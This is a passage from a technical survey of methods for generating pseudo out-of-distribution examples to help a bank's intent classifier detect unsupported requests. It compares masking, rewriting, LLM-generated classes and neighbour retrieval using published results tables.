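Here f(x) is the vector for message x, μ_k is the average vector of class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how messages vary around their class averages. Multiplying by its inverse gives deviations less weight in directions where messages vary a lot.

Suppose the largest distance of any training message is 30, and "why did my top-up fail" has a distance of 12. The procedure ranks the words by attention score, the weight the classifier gives each word when it builds the vector for the whole message. If "top-up" ranks first and masking it raises the distance to 25, which is still below 30, the procedure also masks the next word, "fail". If that raises the distance to 41, which is above 30, the procedure stops and keeps "why did my" followed by two blanks as a pseudo-OOD example. During training, random vocabulary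 words fill the blanks, so the classifier might get "why did my orchard seventeen".

Training then pulls the vectors of each class together and pushes different classes apart, with the pseudo-OOD examples as an extra class. This form of contrastive learning can help even without pseudo-OOD examples, so the relevant baseline is contrastive learning alone. The table gives AUROC for RoBERTa, with the Mahalanobis distance as the OOD score in all three columns.

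| ID data / OOD data | Ordinary training | Contrastive learning | With masked examples too |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, 50 messages per class / its OOD queries | 96.8 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| News, five largest classes / other classes | 79.8 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| Film reviews / business reviews | 64.6 | 90.2 | 92.8 |
| Business reviews / film reviews | 91.0 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| Film reviews / the same reviews, edited | 60.5 | 60.5 | 61.2 |

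The masked examples helped in every comparison, but most of the large improvements came from contrastive learning. The masked examples helped most with business reviews. With the detector set to accept 95% of ID texts, the share of OOD texts it also accepted fell from 60% to 37%. This is a background shift, though, because a positive review of a garage is still positive. The gain was 1.6 points for new classes of news, which are more like the bank's problem.

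The last row uses film reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment. A reversed review belongs to the other known class, so a detector of unseen classes should accept it, and the score of 61 is weak evidence of how well the method works.

The advantage mostly disappeared when BERT replaced RoBERTa. Masked examples lowered AUROC slightly on CLINC150 and raised it by about a point or less elsewhere. The BERT results for ordinary training and contrastive learning are almost identical in every test, which suggests a copying error, so this comparison is uncertain.

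Kim and colleagues argue that the examples work because they are close to the ID data. For CLINC150, the average distance from the ID data, in the paper's units, was 3 for ID test messages, 19 for masked messages and between 33 and 46 for reviews and news. The masked messages were therefore closer than the reviews and news, but still well outside the known classes. With one set of film reviews as ID data, however, masked reviews were farther away (3.3) than the real business reviews that the detector needed to recognise as OOD (2.2).

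Choosing which words to mask matters less than one would expect from the method's design. On CLINC150, masking words with high attention scores gave an AUROC of 97.5, and masking random words gave 96.3. Leaving the blanks empty instead of filling them with random words lowered the AUROC just as much. Kim and colleagues also caution that a high attention score doesn't prove that a word determines the classifier's decision.

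### Keeping the keywords and masking the rest

Masking "top-up" trains a detector to treat messages without familiar banking words as likely to be out-of-distribution, but the bank's difficult messages contain many of those words. For example, "Can I put my dog's photo on my card" contains "card", and a classifier that relies on this word will assign the message to a card-related class.

Sundararaman, Mehta and Carin (2022) reverse the masking in *Pseudo-OOD training for robust language models*. Their method, POORE, keeps the keywords and randomly masks the words around them, so "my card has vanished" might become "card" and three blanks. It chooses keywords by adding up the attention each word receives over the training data, counting it more heavily in messages that lie far from their class average.

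POORE doesn't label the masked messages "other". It starts from a classifier that has finished ordinary training and trains it for one more pass through the data, with an added loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{POR}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{in}}\,\lVert f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\rVert_2$$

The vector f(x) represents the original message and f(x̃) its masked version. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the two vectors move apart, so "card" alone no longer produces the vector of a lost-card message. The loss has no target distance at which it stops falling. The separation is limited instead by the ordinary classification loss, the single pass and a weight that Sundararaman and colleagues tuned for each dataset.

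They tested BERT on three collections of dialogue. In STAR, the OOD messages are those that annotators marked ambiguous or out of scope. In FLOW, they come from conversations where the user strays from the topic. In ROSTD, they are sentences deliberately written to be OOD. They compared the results with the same distance score before the extra training.

| Dataset | AUROC before → after | False positive rate at 90% recall, before → after |
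|---|---|---|
| STAR | 76.9 → 81.1 | 65.3% → 48.3% |
| FLOW | 73.1 → 74.1 | 63.8% → 69.3% |
| ROSTD | 99.5 → 99.5 | 1.0% → 1.0% |

The method clearly helps only on STAR. On FLOW, AUROC rose by a point, but the false positive rate at the chosen threshold rose by more than five points, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would have deployed a detector that rejects more supported requests. On ROSTD there was little room to improve, and the best weight for the new loss was 0.00001, which nearly turns it off.

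The new way of choosing keywords explains only part of the result. Using keywords from an earlier method, MASKER, lowered AUROC on STAR only slightly, from 81.1 to 80.7, but raised the false positive rate from 48.3% to 58.7%.

### What each method needs and what it leaves out

| Method | Needs, besides ID messages | How near its examples are to ID data | What it can't produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIST | BART and a model that detects contradictions | Very near, with one phrase changed | Requests that differ in several phrases at once |
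| PnPOOD | A language model and words from outside OOD text | Same opening words, different topic | Topics missing from the word list |
| Pseudo Outlier Exposure | Only the classifier | Just beyond the furthest ID message | Coherent requests for something new |
| POORE | Only the trained classifier | Same keywords, with the context removed | Requests without a known keyword |

The two masking methods take the least work, and POORE can be added to a detector that is already in use. But customers don't write messages with blanks or random words in them, so a classifier could learn to flag broken sentences. It would then let through a well-formed question about joint accounts. ODIST and PnPOOD give the classifier less opportunity to learn this shortcut, although some of BART's rewrites stop mid-sentence.

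ODIST has the best evidence for the bank's purpose because it is the only one of the four methods tested on Banking. It added 2.6 to 5.5 points there, but the boundary method it was added to accounted for most of the performance. The bank should therefore build the boundaries first and then test whether rewrites improve them.

### Telling a newer model what to change

BART fills gaps without information about the bank's known classes. A current language model can follow an instruction that states the aim of the edit. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes this for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model receives a pair of sentences and a target relationship, with an instruction to make the smallest change to the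 first sentence that produces that relationship. ODIST in effect makes random changes and then checks for a contradiction, whereas this prompt requests one from the start.

The bank could adapt the idea by giving the model a message and the full list of supported requests, then asking for the smallest edit that makes the request unsupported. "Put 50 pounds in my savings" might become "put 50 pounds in my daughter's pension". The list could help the model avoid turning one known class into another, as ODIST could when it changed a restaurant to a hotel. The 2025 paper used its edits to train an inference model, so the benefit for OOD detection still needs to be measured.

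A language model that can tell whether a request belongs to a known class could also detect OOD messages itself. Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on Banking, with half the classes known. A small classifier with a confidence threshold flagged 42.5% of the OOD messages, while GPT-4o flagged 66.0% when given only the class names. When also given up to 45 examples of every class, GPT-4o flagged 53.9% but sorted the known requests much better.

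The best results came from having the small classifier pick the most likely class and GPT-4o, given examples of only that class, accept or reject the choice. With a prompt that encouraged rejection, this method flagged 84.0% of the OOD messages, with an F1 of 89.7 on known classes, compared with 92.7 for the small classifier. On CLINC150, a more neutral prompt flagged 96.8% with almost no loss on known classes.

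In the extended version (2025) of their paper, Zou and colleagues report that language models classifying Banking messages did worse than their BERT detector with ellipsoid boundaries. This may be because choosing among dozens of similar classes and rejecting everything else is harder than checking one proposed class. Sali and Toraman's method still needs a call to a large model for every message, so a bank that can't accept the delay would use the large model to prepare training data instead.

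Even with perfect instructions, a model's rewrites depend on the messages it starts from. Small edits to requests about cards, balances and transfers give requests about other products in much the same form. They are unlikely to produce a question about what happens to an account when its owner dies, or a request for a letter for a visa application. To get those, the bank has to ask the model to write unsupported requests from scratch.

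## Making examples by asking a language model for new classes

The bank can also create examples without editing existing messages, by asking a language model to list requests the bank doesn't support and then write messages making them. These messages can be about mortgages or inheritance even if none of the existing ones are. In published tests, detectors trained on such text beat earlier methods but did much worse than detectors trained on real examples of the new classes in the test. The performance of detectors trained on generated text also depends on which classes the model proposes, though there is little evidence about this effect.

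### Two requirements for a useful example

Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) want each pseudo-OOD example in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* to be plausible, meaning it looks like the task's own data, and semantically novel, meaning it belongs to a new class. For a news classifier, an encyclopedia entry on volcanoes isn't plausible because it doesn't read like news. A football report with a few words changed is plausible, but it is still about sport. A news item about a film festival meets both requirements, as would a request for a joint account in the bank example. Examples that don't meet both can still be useful, as Zhan and colleagues' mixtures were.

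### From "sports" to "entertainment" in two prompts

CoNAL uses one prompt to find new classes and another to write examples of them. One example dataset is AG News, which has news items in four classes, with science and technology held out as the unseen class.

1. The first prompt asks for a diverse list of news genres and starts the list with the known labels: business, sports, world. GPT-3, a large language model, continues it with labels such as "entertainment" and "lifestyle".
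2. After five such completions, the method pools the new labels and uses an online thesaurus to remove synonyms of known ones.
3. The second prompt shows one labelled news item from each known class and ends with a new label drawn at random from the pool. GPT-J, a smaller open model, writes an item to match.
4. The third step repeats until there are 100,000 examples.

The new label is meant to make the generated text novel, and the known items show GPT-J what the text should look like. For the label "weather", GPT-J wrote a report of a snowstorm in the American Northeast. On a dataset of tweets sorted by emotion, with sadness held out, GPT-3 proposed the label "despair", and GPT-J wrote a tweet from someone who loves their friends but sometimes feels not good enough. Other examples did not fit their labels, such as a tweet for "disappointment" whose writer says that nothing will stop them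 from flying away.

The researchers deleted the true held-out label whenever GPT-3 proposed it, partly because GPT-3 might have seen these public datasets in training. They argue that this probably understates the method's performance, since a real user would keep a correct guess. But they kept closely related labels, including "despair" for sadness and "technology" for science and technology, so the effect is probably small.

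A BERT classifier then trains on the known classes and the generated examples. The loss only requires the classifier to be less confident on generated examples than on known ones, since some generated examples belong to known classes. At test time, the classifier marks an input as OOD if the highest class probability is low.

### What the generated text adds

Xu, Ren and Jia tested CoNAL on 14 splits of four datasets into known and held-out classes. The datasets were AG News, the tweets, TREC-10, whose questions are labelled by the type of answer sought, and TACRED, whose sentences are labelled by the relation between two named things, such as a person and an employer. These are the AUROC scores.

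| OOD training examples | TREC-10 | AG News | Emotion | TACRED | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 76.4 | 85.0 | 46.3 | 71.1 |
| None, with kFolden | 84.7 | 72.5 | 85.3 | 53.1 | 73.9 |
| Wikipedia text | 81.0 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 45.2 | 73.7 |
| Generated, without new labels | 88.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 | 49.7 | 77.9 |
| Generated with new labels (CoNAL) | 90.8 | 82.6 | 93.4 | 50.9 | 79.4 |
| Generated with the true label | 92.0 | 84.9 | 94.2 | 51.2 | 80.6 |
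| Real, from the held-out classes | 98.3 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 63.1 | 88.0 |

(The paper prints an average of 74.1 for Wikipedia text, but its four scores average 73.7.)

The best earlier method, kFolden, trains several classifiers that each leave out one known class, and averages their predictions. CoNAL scored 5.5 points higher on average, with almost no change in accuracy on the known classes. The exception was TACRED, the only dataset with many unseen classes (35), where CoNAL scored below kFolden and barely above chance. The bank could get similarly poor results, although TACRED is difficult for other reasons too, since even real examples raised the score only to 63.1.

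Naming new classes accounts for a small part of the gain. When GPT-J's prompt contained one example from each known class but no new label, the detector averaged 77.9, and adding new labels raised that by 1.5 points. The known examples made a larger difference, because with only an instruction such as "Generate a news headline", the average was 74.6, less than a point above the average with Wikipedia text. In these tests, text in the right style helped the detector more than deliberately searching for new classes.

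The generator doesn't need to be large. Xu, Ren and Jia tried generators with from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and all of them improved on ordinary training. Larger ones generally did better, but the smallest was competitive with a model about five times its size, perhaps because it had trained on a larger collection of text. On the tweets, size made little difference, since a tweet can just name the emotion. Using GPT-J to propose the labels as well, with 100 completions in place of GPT-3's five, lowered the average AUROC only from 79.4 to 78.7.

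CoNAL also doesn't need 100,000 examples. With 1,000, it improved on ordinary training on all four datasets, and far fewer were enough on most of them. This result uses a different measure, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which averages the classifier's accuracy as it answers the inputs it is most confident about first, then more and more of the rest. Any answer to an OOD input counts as wrong. With 100,000 examples, CoNAL raised this area from 89.3 to 92.3. Generating them took several hours on one graphics card, so a bank could generate 1,000 in minutes.

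The benefit was smaller for stronger classifiers. Without CoNAL, RoBERTa-large scored 2.8 points above BERT on the same measure, almost as much as CoNAL added to BERT. CoNAL still improved the larger classifiers on average, but a bank that uses a better encoder should measure the gain again with it.

### Why real examples did so much better

Training with the same loss on real examples of the held-out classes gave an average AUROC of 88.0, compared with 79.4 for CoNAL. Outlier exposure, which is stricter, reached 96.7 with the real examples.

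Most of the gap between 79.4 and 88.0 comes from the text GPT-J generates. Giving it the true held-out label added only 1.2 points, and replacing its text with real text added another 7.4. One of its examples for "technology" is about Yahoo Japan buying a majority stake in another company, which reads like business news, a known class. GPT-J's text is weak by current standards, so a newer model might well close part of the gap, but someone would need to repeat the experiment to confirm this.

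The real examples came from exactly the classes in the test, and in 13 of the 14 splits that was a single class. The gap between generated and real examples therefore shows how much representative data help, and isn't an argument for training on just any small labelled set. If Ye, Chen and Zheng had tested their shirt-trained detector only on shirts, they would likewise have seen the gain and missed the damage to recall on boots. If the bank's 100 labelled messages are mostly about music and weather, the bank can't tell from this comparison whether they would work better than generated text on requests for mortgages.

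CoNAL's prompts also listed three to six known classes, most of them broad, so a new one was easy to find. A bank with 77 narrow classes would have to list them all, and many of the classes the model proposed would probably be requests the bank already supports under another name.

### When the prompt describes the test

Abbas and colleagues tell the model what kind of text to write, without first searching for new labels. They used Llama 3 70B, an open language model, to generate OOD examples for two classifiers, one that detects toxic online comments and one that judges whether a chatbot's answers about unethical behaviour are harmful. For OOD text from another domain, such as mathematics, the model first wrote a few questions and then used them as examples for writing more. For OOD text closer to the known data, the prompt included real ID examples as a guide to style.

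The researchers then trained Llama-2 13B, a smaller model, on three labels, such as toxic, non-toxic and OOD. They compared it with four OOD scores that need no OOD examples, including the highest class probability, and with the same model trained on real text from the OOD dataset used in the test. The table shows the share of OOD texts each detector missed when it accepted 95% of ID texts. The scores column gives the best result of the four.

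| ID data | OOD data | Scores | Generated examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Mathematics problems | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online comments | Programming problems | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Online comments | Statements about minorities | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Chatbot answers | Mathematics problems | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
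| Chatbot answers | Programming problems | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chatbot answers | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Chatbot answers | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

The improvement over the scores is very large, but for all eight pairs the prompt described the kind of OOD text used in the test. For film reviews, the prompt specified film reviews. For the drugs and weapons category, it specified questions on drug abuse, weapons and banned substances, and listed examples including laughing gas and rhinoceros horn. The mathematics prompt also specified four hash signs before each final answer, the format used in GSM8K, the collection of problems in the test. The detector of harmful answers takes both the question and the solution as input, so it could have learned to recognise the hash signs.

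These results show that a description can often replace a collection of examples, provided that someone knows what to describe. The bank's staff can use this method because they know the bank offers no mortgages and can ask for messages about them. The results don't show that the detector will catch requests nobody thought of. One experiment in the paper comes closer to testing that. A toxicity detector trained on generated statements about minorities and generated mathematics problems missed no programming problems, though its training data included none. But this was an easy test, because mathematics and programming problems both look nothing like online comments.

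Some of the OOD texts also weren't new in meaning, because a hateful statement about a minority is still toxic. The detector labelled 86 statements about minorities as toxic instead of OOD, and 77 of them were toxic, so for those 77 the change was only a background shift.

Adding the OOD label sometimes made the classifier less accurate on ID data. On chatbot answers, with sexual content, drugs and weapons as OOD, ID accuracy fell from 83.5% without OOD training to 68.9% with generated examples and 73.5% with real ones. A loss of 14.6 points would be unacceptable to most users, though the paper describes it as a slight deviation. A separate binary detector avoids the problem because it leaves the original classifier unchanged. In the toxicity tests where Abbas and colleagues tried one, it detected OOD texts about as well as the three-label model, missing 8.1% of film reviews and 14.5% of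 statements about minorities.

Better OOD detection also didn't always reduce overall errors. When the system could decline the inputs it was least sure of, the detector trained on generated text led to fewer errors than the scores did on both toxicity pairs tested. On the two harder harm pairs, declining by plain confidence led to slightly fewer errors. It removed fewer OOD texts, but it also removed ID texts that the classifier was likely to get wrong.

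The ninth test used Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training so that the language model learns to give better ones. It picked the better of two answers 98% of the time for chat but only 58% for reasoning. Abbas and colleagues treated chat as ID and mathematics and programming as OOD, and trained a one-layer detector on top of the frozen reward model. The detector was right 94.8% of the time when trained on generated examples and 95.2% when trained on real ones. The paper doesn't include the prompt used to generate examples for this test. Although its introduction mentions misaligned output as an application, this detector only recognises topics on which the reward model is unreliable, not misaligned answers.

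### Proposed classes without any examples

Image detectors can use a proposed class without generating a single example of it. CLIP, the pretrained model that matches images to text, can compare a photograph with any label. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask GPT-3.5 for classes that look like the known ones and add these L labels to the K known labels. If p_i(x) is the probability that CLIP's similarities give label i for image x, the score is

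$$S(x)=\max_{i\le K}p_i(x)-\beta\max_{K<k\le K+L}p_k(x)$$

with β set to 0.25, and a low score means OOD. The proposed class doesn't have to be the right one. In one example GPT-3.5 proposed "submarine", and photographs of steam locomotives matched that label better than any known class, so the detector could flag them. Cao and colleagues consider it unlikely that the proposals will include the true OOD classes in real use.

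Correct guesses would help a great deal, though. With half the classes of birds, cars, foods and pets held out, the average AUROC was 78.2 with known labels only, 81.8 with 500 proposed labels and 89.6 with the true ones. A simpler score without proposals also reached 81.8, although the proposed labels did better at a fixed threshold. The true labels beat the proposed ones by 7.8 points here, compared with 1.2 in CoNAL. The two methods use labels differently, but the larger gap may also be partly because fine-grained classes are harder to guess, since knowing that the unseen class is another bird isn't enough to identify which one. The bank's classes are also narrow, which makes them more like the bird classes than like news genres.

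Later methods give the model pictures as well as words. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, have a multimodal model list what surrounds the main object in a photograph, such as the bamboo and railings around a panda. An image generator then gradually replaces the panda with these surroundings, guided by an OOD score. Training on the results raised AUROC by 2.8 points over the best existing method on a large benchmark. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, build on the method of Cao and colleagues by showing the model a typical photograph of each known class before asking for look-alikes. In tests with closely related classes, this cut the share of OOD images missed from 6.7% to 4.5%. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (November 2026) warns that methods relying on "none of the above" prompts and generated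 negatives are sensitive to the prompt's wording, and that their settings may not carry over to other datasets.

### The language model has a selection bias too

If a bank trains on generated text instead of its logs, its training set over-represents the requests a language model tends to propose rather than the ones its staff noticed. A single list of proposals may well stay within a narrow area, and the proposals as a whole may well favour classes that are common and easy to name.

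Xu, Ren and Jia noticed in preliminary experiments that a single completion tended to give too many labels from one narrow subcategory, so they pool labels from several completions. They give no figures for this tendency. A plausible explanation is that each label a language model writes depends on the ones before it. After "mortgage application", for example, the list might continue with "mortgage overpayment" and "remortgaging".

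To see why pooling helps, suppose that each completion settles on one theme and that a share g of completions settle on a particular one. The chance that n separate completions all miss it is

$$P(\text{missed})=(1-g)^n$$

Asking a model for several short lists instead of one long one helps find themes that are somewhat rare, but does little for those the model almost never produces. If 10% of completions are about what happens when a customer dies, one list of 20 requests misses that theme 90% of the time, five lists of four requests miss it 59% of the time, and 20 lists of one request miss it 12% of the time. If a theme comes up in only one completion in a thousand, 20 lists still miss it 98% of the time.

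Xu, Liu and colleagues report a related pattern with images. When they showed the model a known photograph, its proposals stayed close to that photograph, which helped with near OOD images but hurt with far ones. They inferred this from the proposals and the detection results and did not measure how far the proposals were from the photographs. For far OOD images, they first ask the model for a label, then generate a picture of it and ask again while showing the model that picture.

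The same paper reports a test of how much the choice of proposed labels matters. With birds as ID data and far OOD images, the method's AUROC was 98.69, and replacing its proposed labels with random words from a dictionary database gave 98.57. If the OOD inputs are plainly different from the ID data, almost any outside label works, and a bias in the proposals has little effect. The bias should matter more for near OOD inputs, where using the true labels made a large difference in the experiment by Cao and colleagues.

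A language model may tend to suggest common, easily named classes, though none of these papers measures this. This is a reasonable conjecture because a language model learns from what people write, and people write far more about mortgages than about releasing a dead parent's safe-deposit box. Starting from a class name also excludes messages that don't fit a named class. A customer might describe a strange letter without asking for anything, or combine a supported request with an unsupported one, and neither is likely to appear in a list of banking services. Xu, Ren and Jia acknowledge the general problem when they write that outliers unexpected to the language model might still confuse the detector.

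CoNAL partly corrects for label frequency by pooling the labels and drawing from the pool at random, so a label that appeared in all five completions gets no more examples than one that appeared once. But a class that never appeared still gets no examples, and near-synonyms are still counted separately. If the pool contains "despair", "misery", "gloom" and "curiosity", three quarters of the examples will be about much the same emotion. The bank could group similar labels first and give each group an equal number of examples.

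### Writing code instead of examples

A language model can also target a detector's weaknesses without naming any classes. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as an Algorithmist*, do this for tables of numbers, such as records of financial transactions. Their system, LLM-DAS, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise how a type of detector works and then write Python code that makes anomalies this detector should miss. An isolation forest, for example, splits the data repeatedly and treats a record as anomalous if a few splits separate it from the rest. The code for this detector takes the normal records it scores as most unusual and moves them into emptier regions, in a way meant to keep them hard to separate. Gemini never receives the data, so the records stay private and the same code works on any dataset. A classifier then learns to tell normal records from the new ones, and the system adds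 its score to the original detector's. Over 36 datasets and five types of detector, average AUROC rose by between 2.7 and 4.4 points, although each detector failed to improve on at least 8 datasets. In a comparison on seven datasets, code written for the detector being used raised its average score on a precision-recall measure by about 3 points, while code written for a different type lowered it by about 2, and by 19 on one dataset.

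This method avoids the bias towards topics that are common in written text, because the new records depend on where the detector is weak. But it introduces another bias, because every new record starts from an unusual normal record, so more distant regions may stay empty. Text is also harder to alter this way than numbers. To adapt the method, the bank could show a language model some supported requests that its detector nearly flagged, explain how the detector scores messages, and ask for unsupported requests that the detector would probably accept. Ye, Li and colleagues tested only tables, so the bank would have to run its own test on text.

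### Checking the proposals against the logs

The bank can get a rough measure of the model's bias from the 100 OOD messages its staff have already labelled. It sorts them into kinds, asks the model for unsupported requests without showing it the messages, and counts how many of the kinds appear among the proposals. If the model proposes 12 of 15 kinds, its list probably covers most of the unsupported requests customers make. If it proposes 5, the bank should vary the prompt, for instance by asking separately about bereavement, divorce, moving abroad and starting a business, and count again. The logs also have gaps, so a high count doesn't prove that the list is complete. But the two sources probably miss different things. Staff overlook requests that failed without drawing attention, and a language model can easily propose those if they have a common name. For kinds that appear only in the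 logs, the bank has a few real messages to start from.

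## Expanding a small labelled set with similar text

The bank can add to the few real messages its staff have labelled by searching other text for similar sentences. Most of the new examples belong to kinds the staff had already found, so the bank also needs examples that aren't derived from the labelled set to cover the missing kinds. Anomaly detection methods that combine both types of example detect unseen kinds better than methods trained only on labelled anomalies, but they still detect unseen kinds much less well than familiar ones.

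### GOLD, step by step

*GOLD* (Chen and Yu, 2021) expands a small set of real OOD conversations in five steps:

1. People label a seed set of OOD conversations, equal in number to 1% of the ID training examples.
2. An encoder turns the last customer message of each seed, and every sentence in another corpus, into vectors. The method picks the sentences whose vectors point in the most similar direction to the seed's.
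3. Each matching sentence replaces one randomly chosen customer message in the seed conversation. The assistant's messages stay as they were.
4. Three existing detectors vote on the result, and the method keeps it if at least two call it OOD. This continues until each seed has 24 accepted examples.
5. A binary classifier trains on the ID conversations, the seeds and the accepted examples.

For the seed "Do you know if it will rain on Friday?", one match was "Will it rain that day?". If a bank customer asks for a balance and then for a mortgage, the swap may replace either message. If the conversation has only one customer message, the swap replaces the whole seed, so the method amounts to retrieving similar sentences.

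The three voters are the best detector from each of three families. The first family uses the classifier's output probabilities, the second uses distance from known examples, and the third runs the classifier several times with random parts switched off and flags a message if the runs disagree. The third family had only one member, Dropout, whose AUROC on the test data was between 50 and 53, close to guessing. The other two detectors therefore both had to vote OOD if Dropout rarely did, but one of them was enough if Dropout usually did.

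### What the expansion adds

Chen and Yu tested GOLD on STAR, FLOW and ROSTD, three dialogue collections that Sundararaman and colleagues later used for POORE. The seed sets had about 220, 600 and 305 examples. The seven baselines, which include the voters, learned only from ID data, although such methods usually need a few OOD examples to set their thresholds. The table gives AUROC and then the false positive rate at 90% recall, with the best baseline value on each measure.

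| Training | STAR | FLOW | ROSTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of seven baselines | 80.0 / 58.2% | 72.2 / 67.8% | 98.2 / 3.9% |
| GOLD, matches from a paraphrase model | 85.4 / 47.5% | 77.7 / 60.4% | 99.7 / 0.2% |
| GOLD, matches from word vectors (GloVe) | 86.8 / 40.9% | 80.2 / 49.5% | 99.9 / 0.1% |
| GOLD, random matches | 85.3 / 45.4% | 76.9 / 62.0% | 99.8 / 0.2% |
| All the labelled OOD examples | 98.7 / 2.6% | 89.3 / 39.8% | 100.0 / 0.0% |

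GOLD beat every baseline on all three datasets. Part of the gain comes from the real seeds, which the baselines didn't train on, but AUROC also rose as Chen and Yu added matches, up to about 24 per seed.

More real examples would have helped far more than artificial ones. On STAR, GOLD turned 220 real conversations into about 5,300 artificial ones and still wrongly flagged 40.9% of supported messages at 90% recall. With all 1,248 labelled conversations and no artificial ones, that figure was 2.6%. If the bank can afford to label another thousand OOD messages, it should do so before generating artificial ones.

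Chen and Yu summarise their results as relative gains of 52.4%, 48.9% and 50.3% over the median baseline, but don't name the measure. From their table, the gains for the GloVe version work out to 17% to 23% in AUROC and 89% to 139% in AUPR. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A detector that guesses at random would have an AUPR equal to the share of OOD inputs, which is about 6% on STAR.

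### The corpus matters more than the match

Choosing the closest matches with a model trained to find paraphrases worked about as well as choosing sentences at random. GloVe, which combines the vectors of individual words, usually worked better than both. Chen and Yu suggest that near-paraphrases make the classifier overfit because it trains repeatedly on almost the same example.

The choice of corpus had a larger effect than the matching method. The main results use a mixture of Quora questions, task-oriented dialogues, informal chat and CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. On STAR, random matches gave an AUPR of 43.8 with this mixture and 24.5 with medical questions. Switching to GloVe matches with the mixture raised AUPR only to 44.5. Of the four sources, the Quora questions were the most consistent, probably because many of them are reasonable questions that the assistant can't answer.

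Chen and Yu then changed one thing at a time, with Quora as the corpus and GloVe for matching. They label these scores AUROC, but the values fit their AUPR results.

| Change | STAR | FLOW | ROSTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 31.7 | 98.8 |
| No vote, every candidate kept | 24.9 | 25.5 | 93.1 |
| Half the seeds, twice the matches per seed | 19.8 | 21.1 | 88.6 |
| Only the last customer message swapped | 36.8 | 29.8 | 96.6 |
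| Medical questions as the corpus | 27.2 | 22.8 | 98.7 |
| Unlabelled text from the same dataset as the corpus | 21.9 | 15.1 | 96.3 |

Small differences in this table may be noise. ROSTD conversations have only one message, so swapping the last message is the same as swapping a random one, yet the two scores differ by 2.2 points.

The vote clearly helped, especially on STAR, where some Quora questions overlap with supported topics, but it didn't make up for a bad corpus. Unlabelled text from the same dataset gave the worst results, probably because most of it consists of supported requests and too many of them passed the vote. Chen and Yu conclude that the most useful examples lie near the border between ID and OOD text. On this view, medical questions are too far from the border, and most unlabelled messages are on the ID side of it. They infer this by comparing results across corpora that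 also differ in style and topic.

Halving the number of seeds hurt performance most on STAR and ROSTD, even though the number of artificial examples stayed the same. More neighbours per seed therefore didn't make up for having fewer seeds.

### Do the neighbours inherit the bias?

Chen and Yu argue that real OOD messages are a better starting point for synthetic OOD examples than ID messages are. Because ID messages come from a different distribution, altering them should give poorer imitations. ODIST's rewrites fit this argument, because most were OOD but they covered little of what is OOD. Chen and Yu's closest test is on ROSTD, where GOLD reached an AUROC of 99.9 and an earlier generator that imitates ID text reached 99.0. But GOLD also had 305 real OOD sentences, so the comparison doesn't show which starting point is better.

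If the seed examples leave out some kinds of OOD text, text similar to them may leave out the same kinds. GOLD's tests don't show whether this happens, because they draw the seeds from the same OOD data used for testing. In practice the two can differ. For example, if a bank's staff overlooked mortgage requests when collecting seeds, the seeds would lack a kind of request that customers send.

An example shows where each approach works. Suppose an encoder places messages on a plane, with transfers at (0, 0) and savings at (4, 0). The detector gives each message the label of its nearest training example. Customers also ask about music and mortgages, but the seed set contains only one music request, at (−3, 4). Its three nearest sentences in another corpus, all about music, are at (−2, 3), (−4, 4) and (−3, 5). The other approach starts from ID data and mixes transfers with savings to produce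 an example at (2, 0). The detector must then label a music request at (−1, 2) and a mortgage request at (2, 1).

| OOD training examples | Music request | Mortgage request |
|---|---|---|
| The seed | missed | missed |
| The seed and its three neighbours | flagged | missed |
| The mixture | missed | flagged |
| The seed, its neighbours and the mixture | flagged | flagged |

The music request is 2.2 from transfers and 2.8 from the seed, but 1.4 from the seed's nearest neighbour, so adding that neighbour lets the detector catch it. The mortgage request is 2.2 from both known classes and 4.5 from the nearest music sentence, but only 1 from the mixture. Even if the corpus contains a mortgage sentence at (2, 2), that sentence is 5.4 from the seed, and the search would take every closer sentence first. Chen and Yu are therefore right about the kind of request in the seed set, but the objection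 holds for the kind missing from it. The mixture catches this mortgage request only because it lies between two known classes. All four detectors would miss it if it were at (6, 3), beyond savings.

How much bias the expanded set inherits depends on how often a match belongs to a different kind from its seed. Let ρ_j be the share of kind j in the seed set, and T_jk the share of matches for seeds of kind j that belong to kind k. Before the vote, the share of kind k among the new examples is

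$$\rho'_k=\sum_j\rho_j\,T_{jk}$$

If every match belongs to the same kind as its seed, the shares don't change, and a missing kind stays missing. If the matches are random, every T_jk equals the share of kind k in the corpus, so the corpus's bias replaces the seeds' bias. Loose matching falls in between. Suppose 20% of the bank's 100 seeds are about overdrafts, and 5% of the matches for those overdraft seeds are about mortgages. Mortgages then make up 1% of the new examples, or 24 of 2,400. The shirt and sneaker experiments suggest that even a few examples of a missing kind can help a lot. But the vote may discard some of them if the voters also mistake mortgage requests for supported ones.

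Chen and Yu's conclusion is partly in line with the objection. They recommend making the artificial examples as diverse as possible, and moving away from ID data rather than towards the known OOD examples. Lang and colleagues describe another method for small labelled sets, which shifts the internal representation of an OOD example in the direction that makes classification hardest. This method needs no second corpus, but each new example still starts from a labelled one.

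### Adding examples that don't start from the seeds

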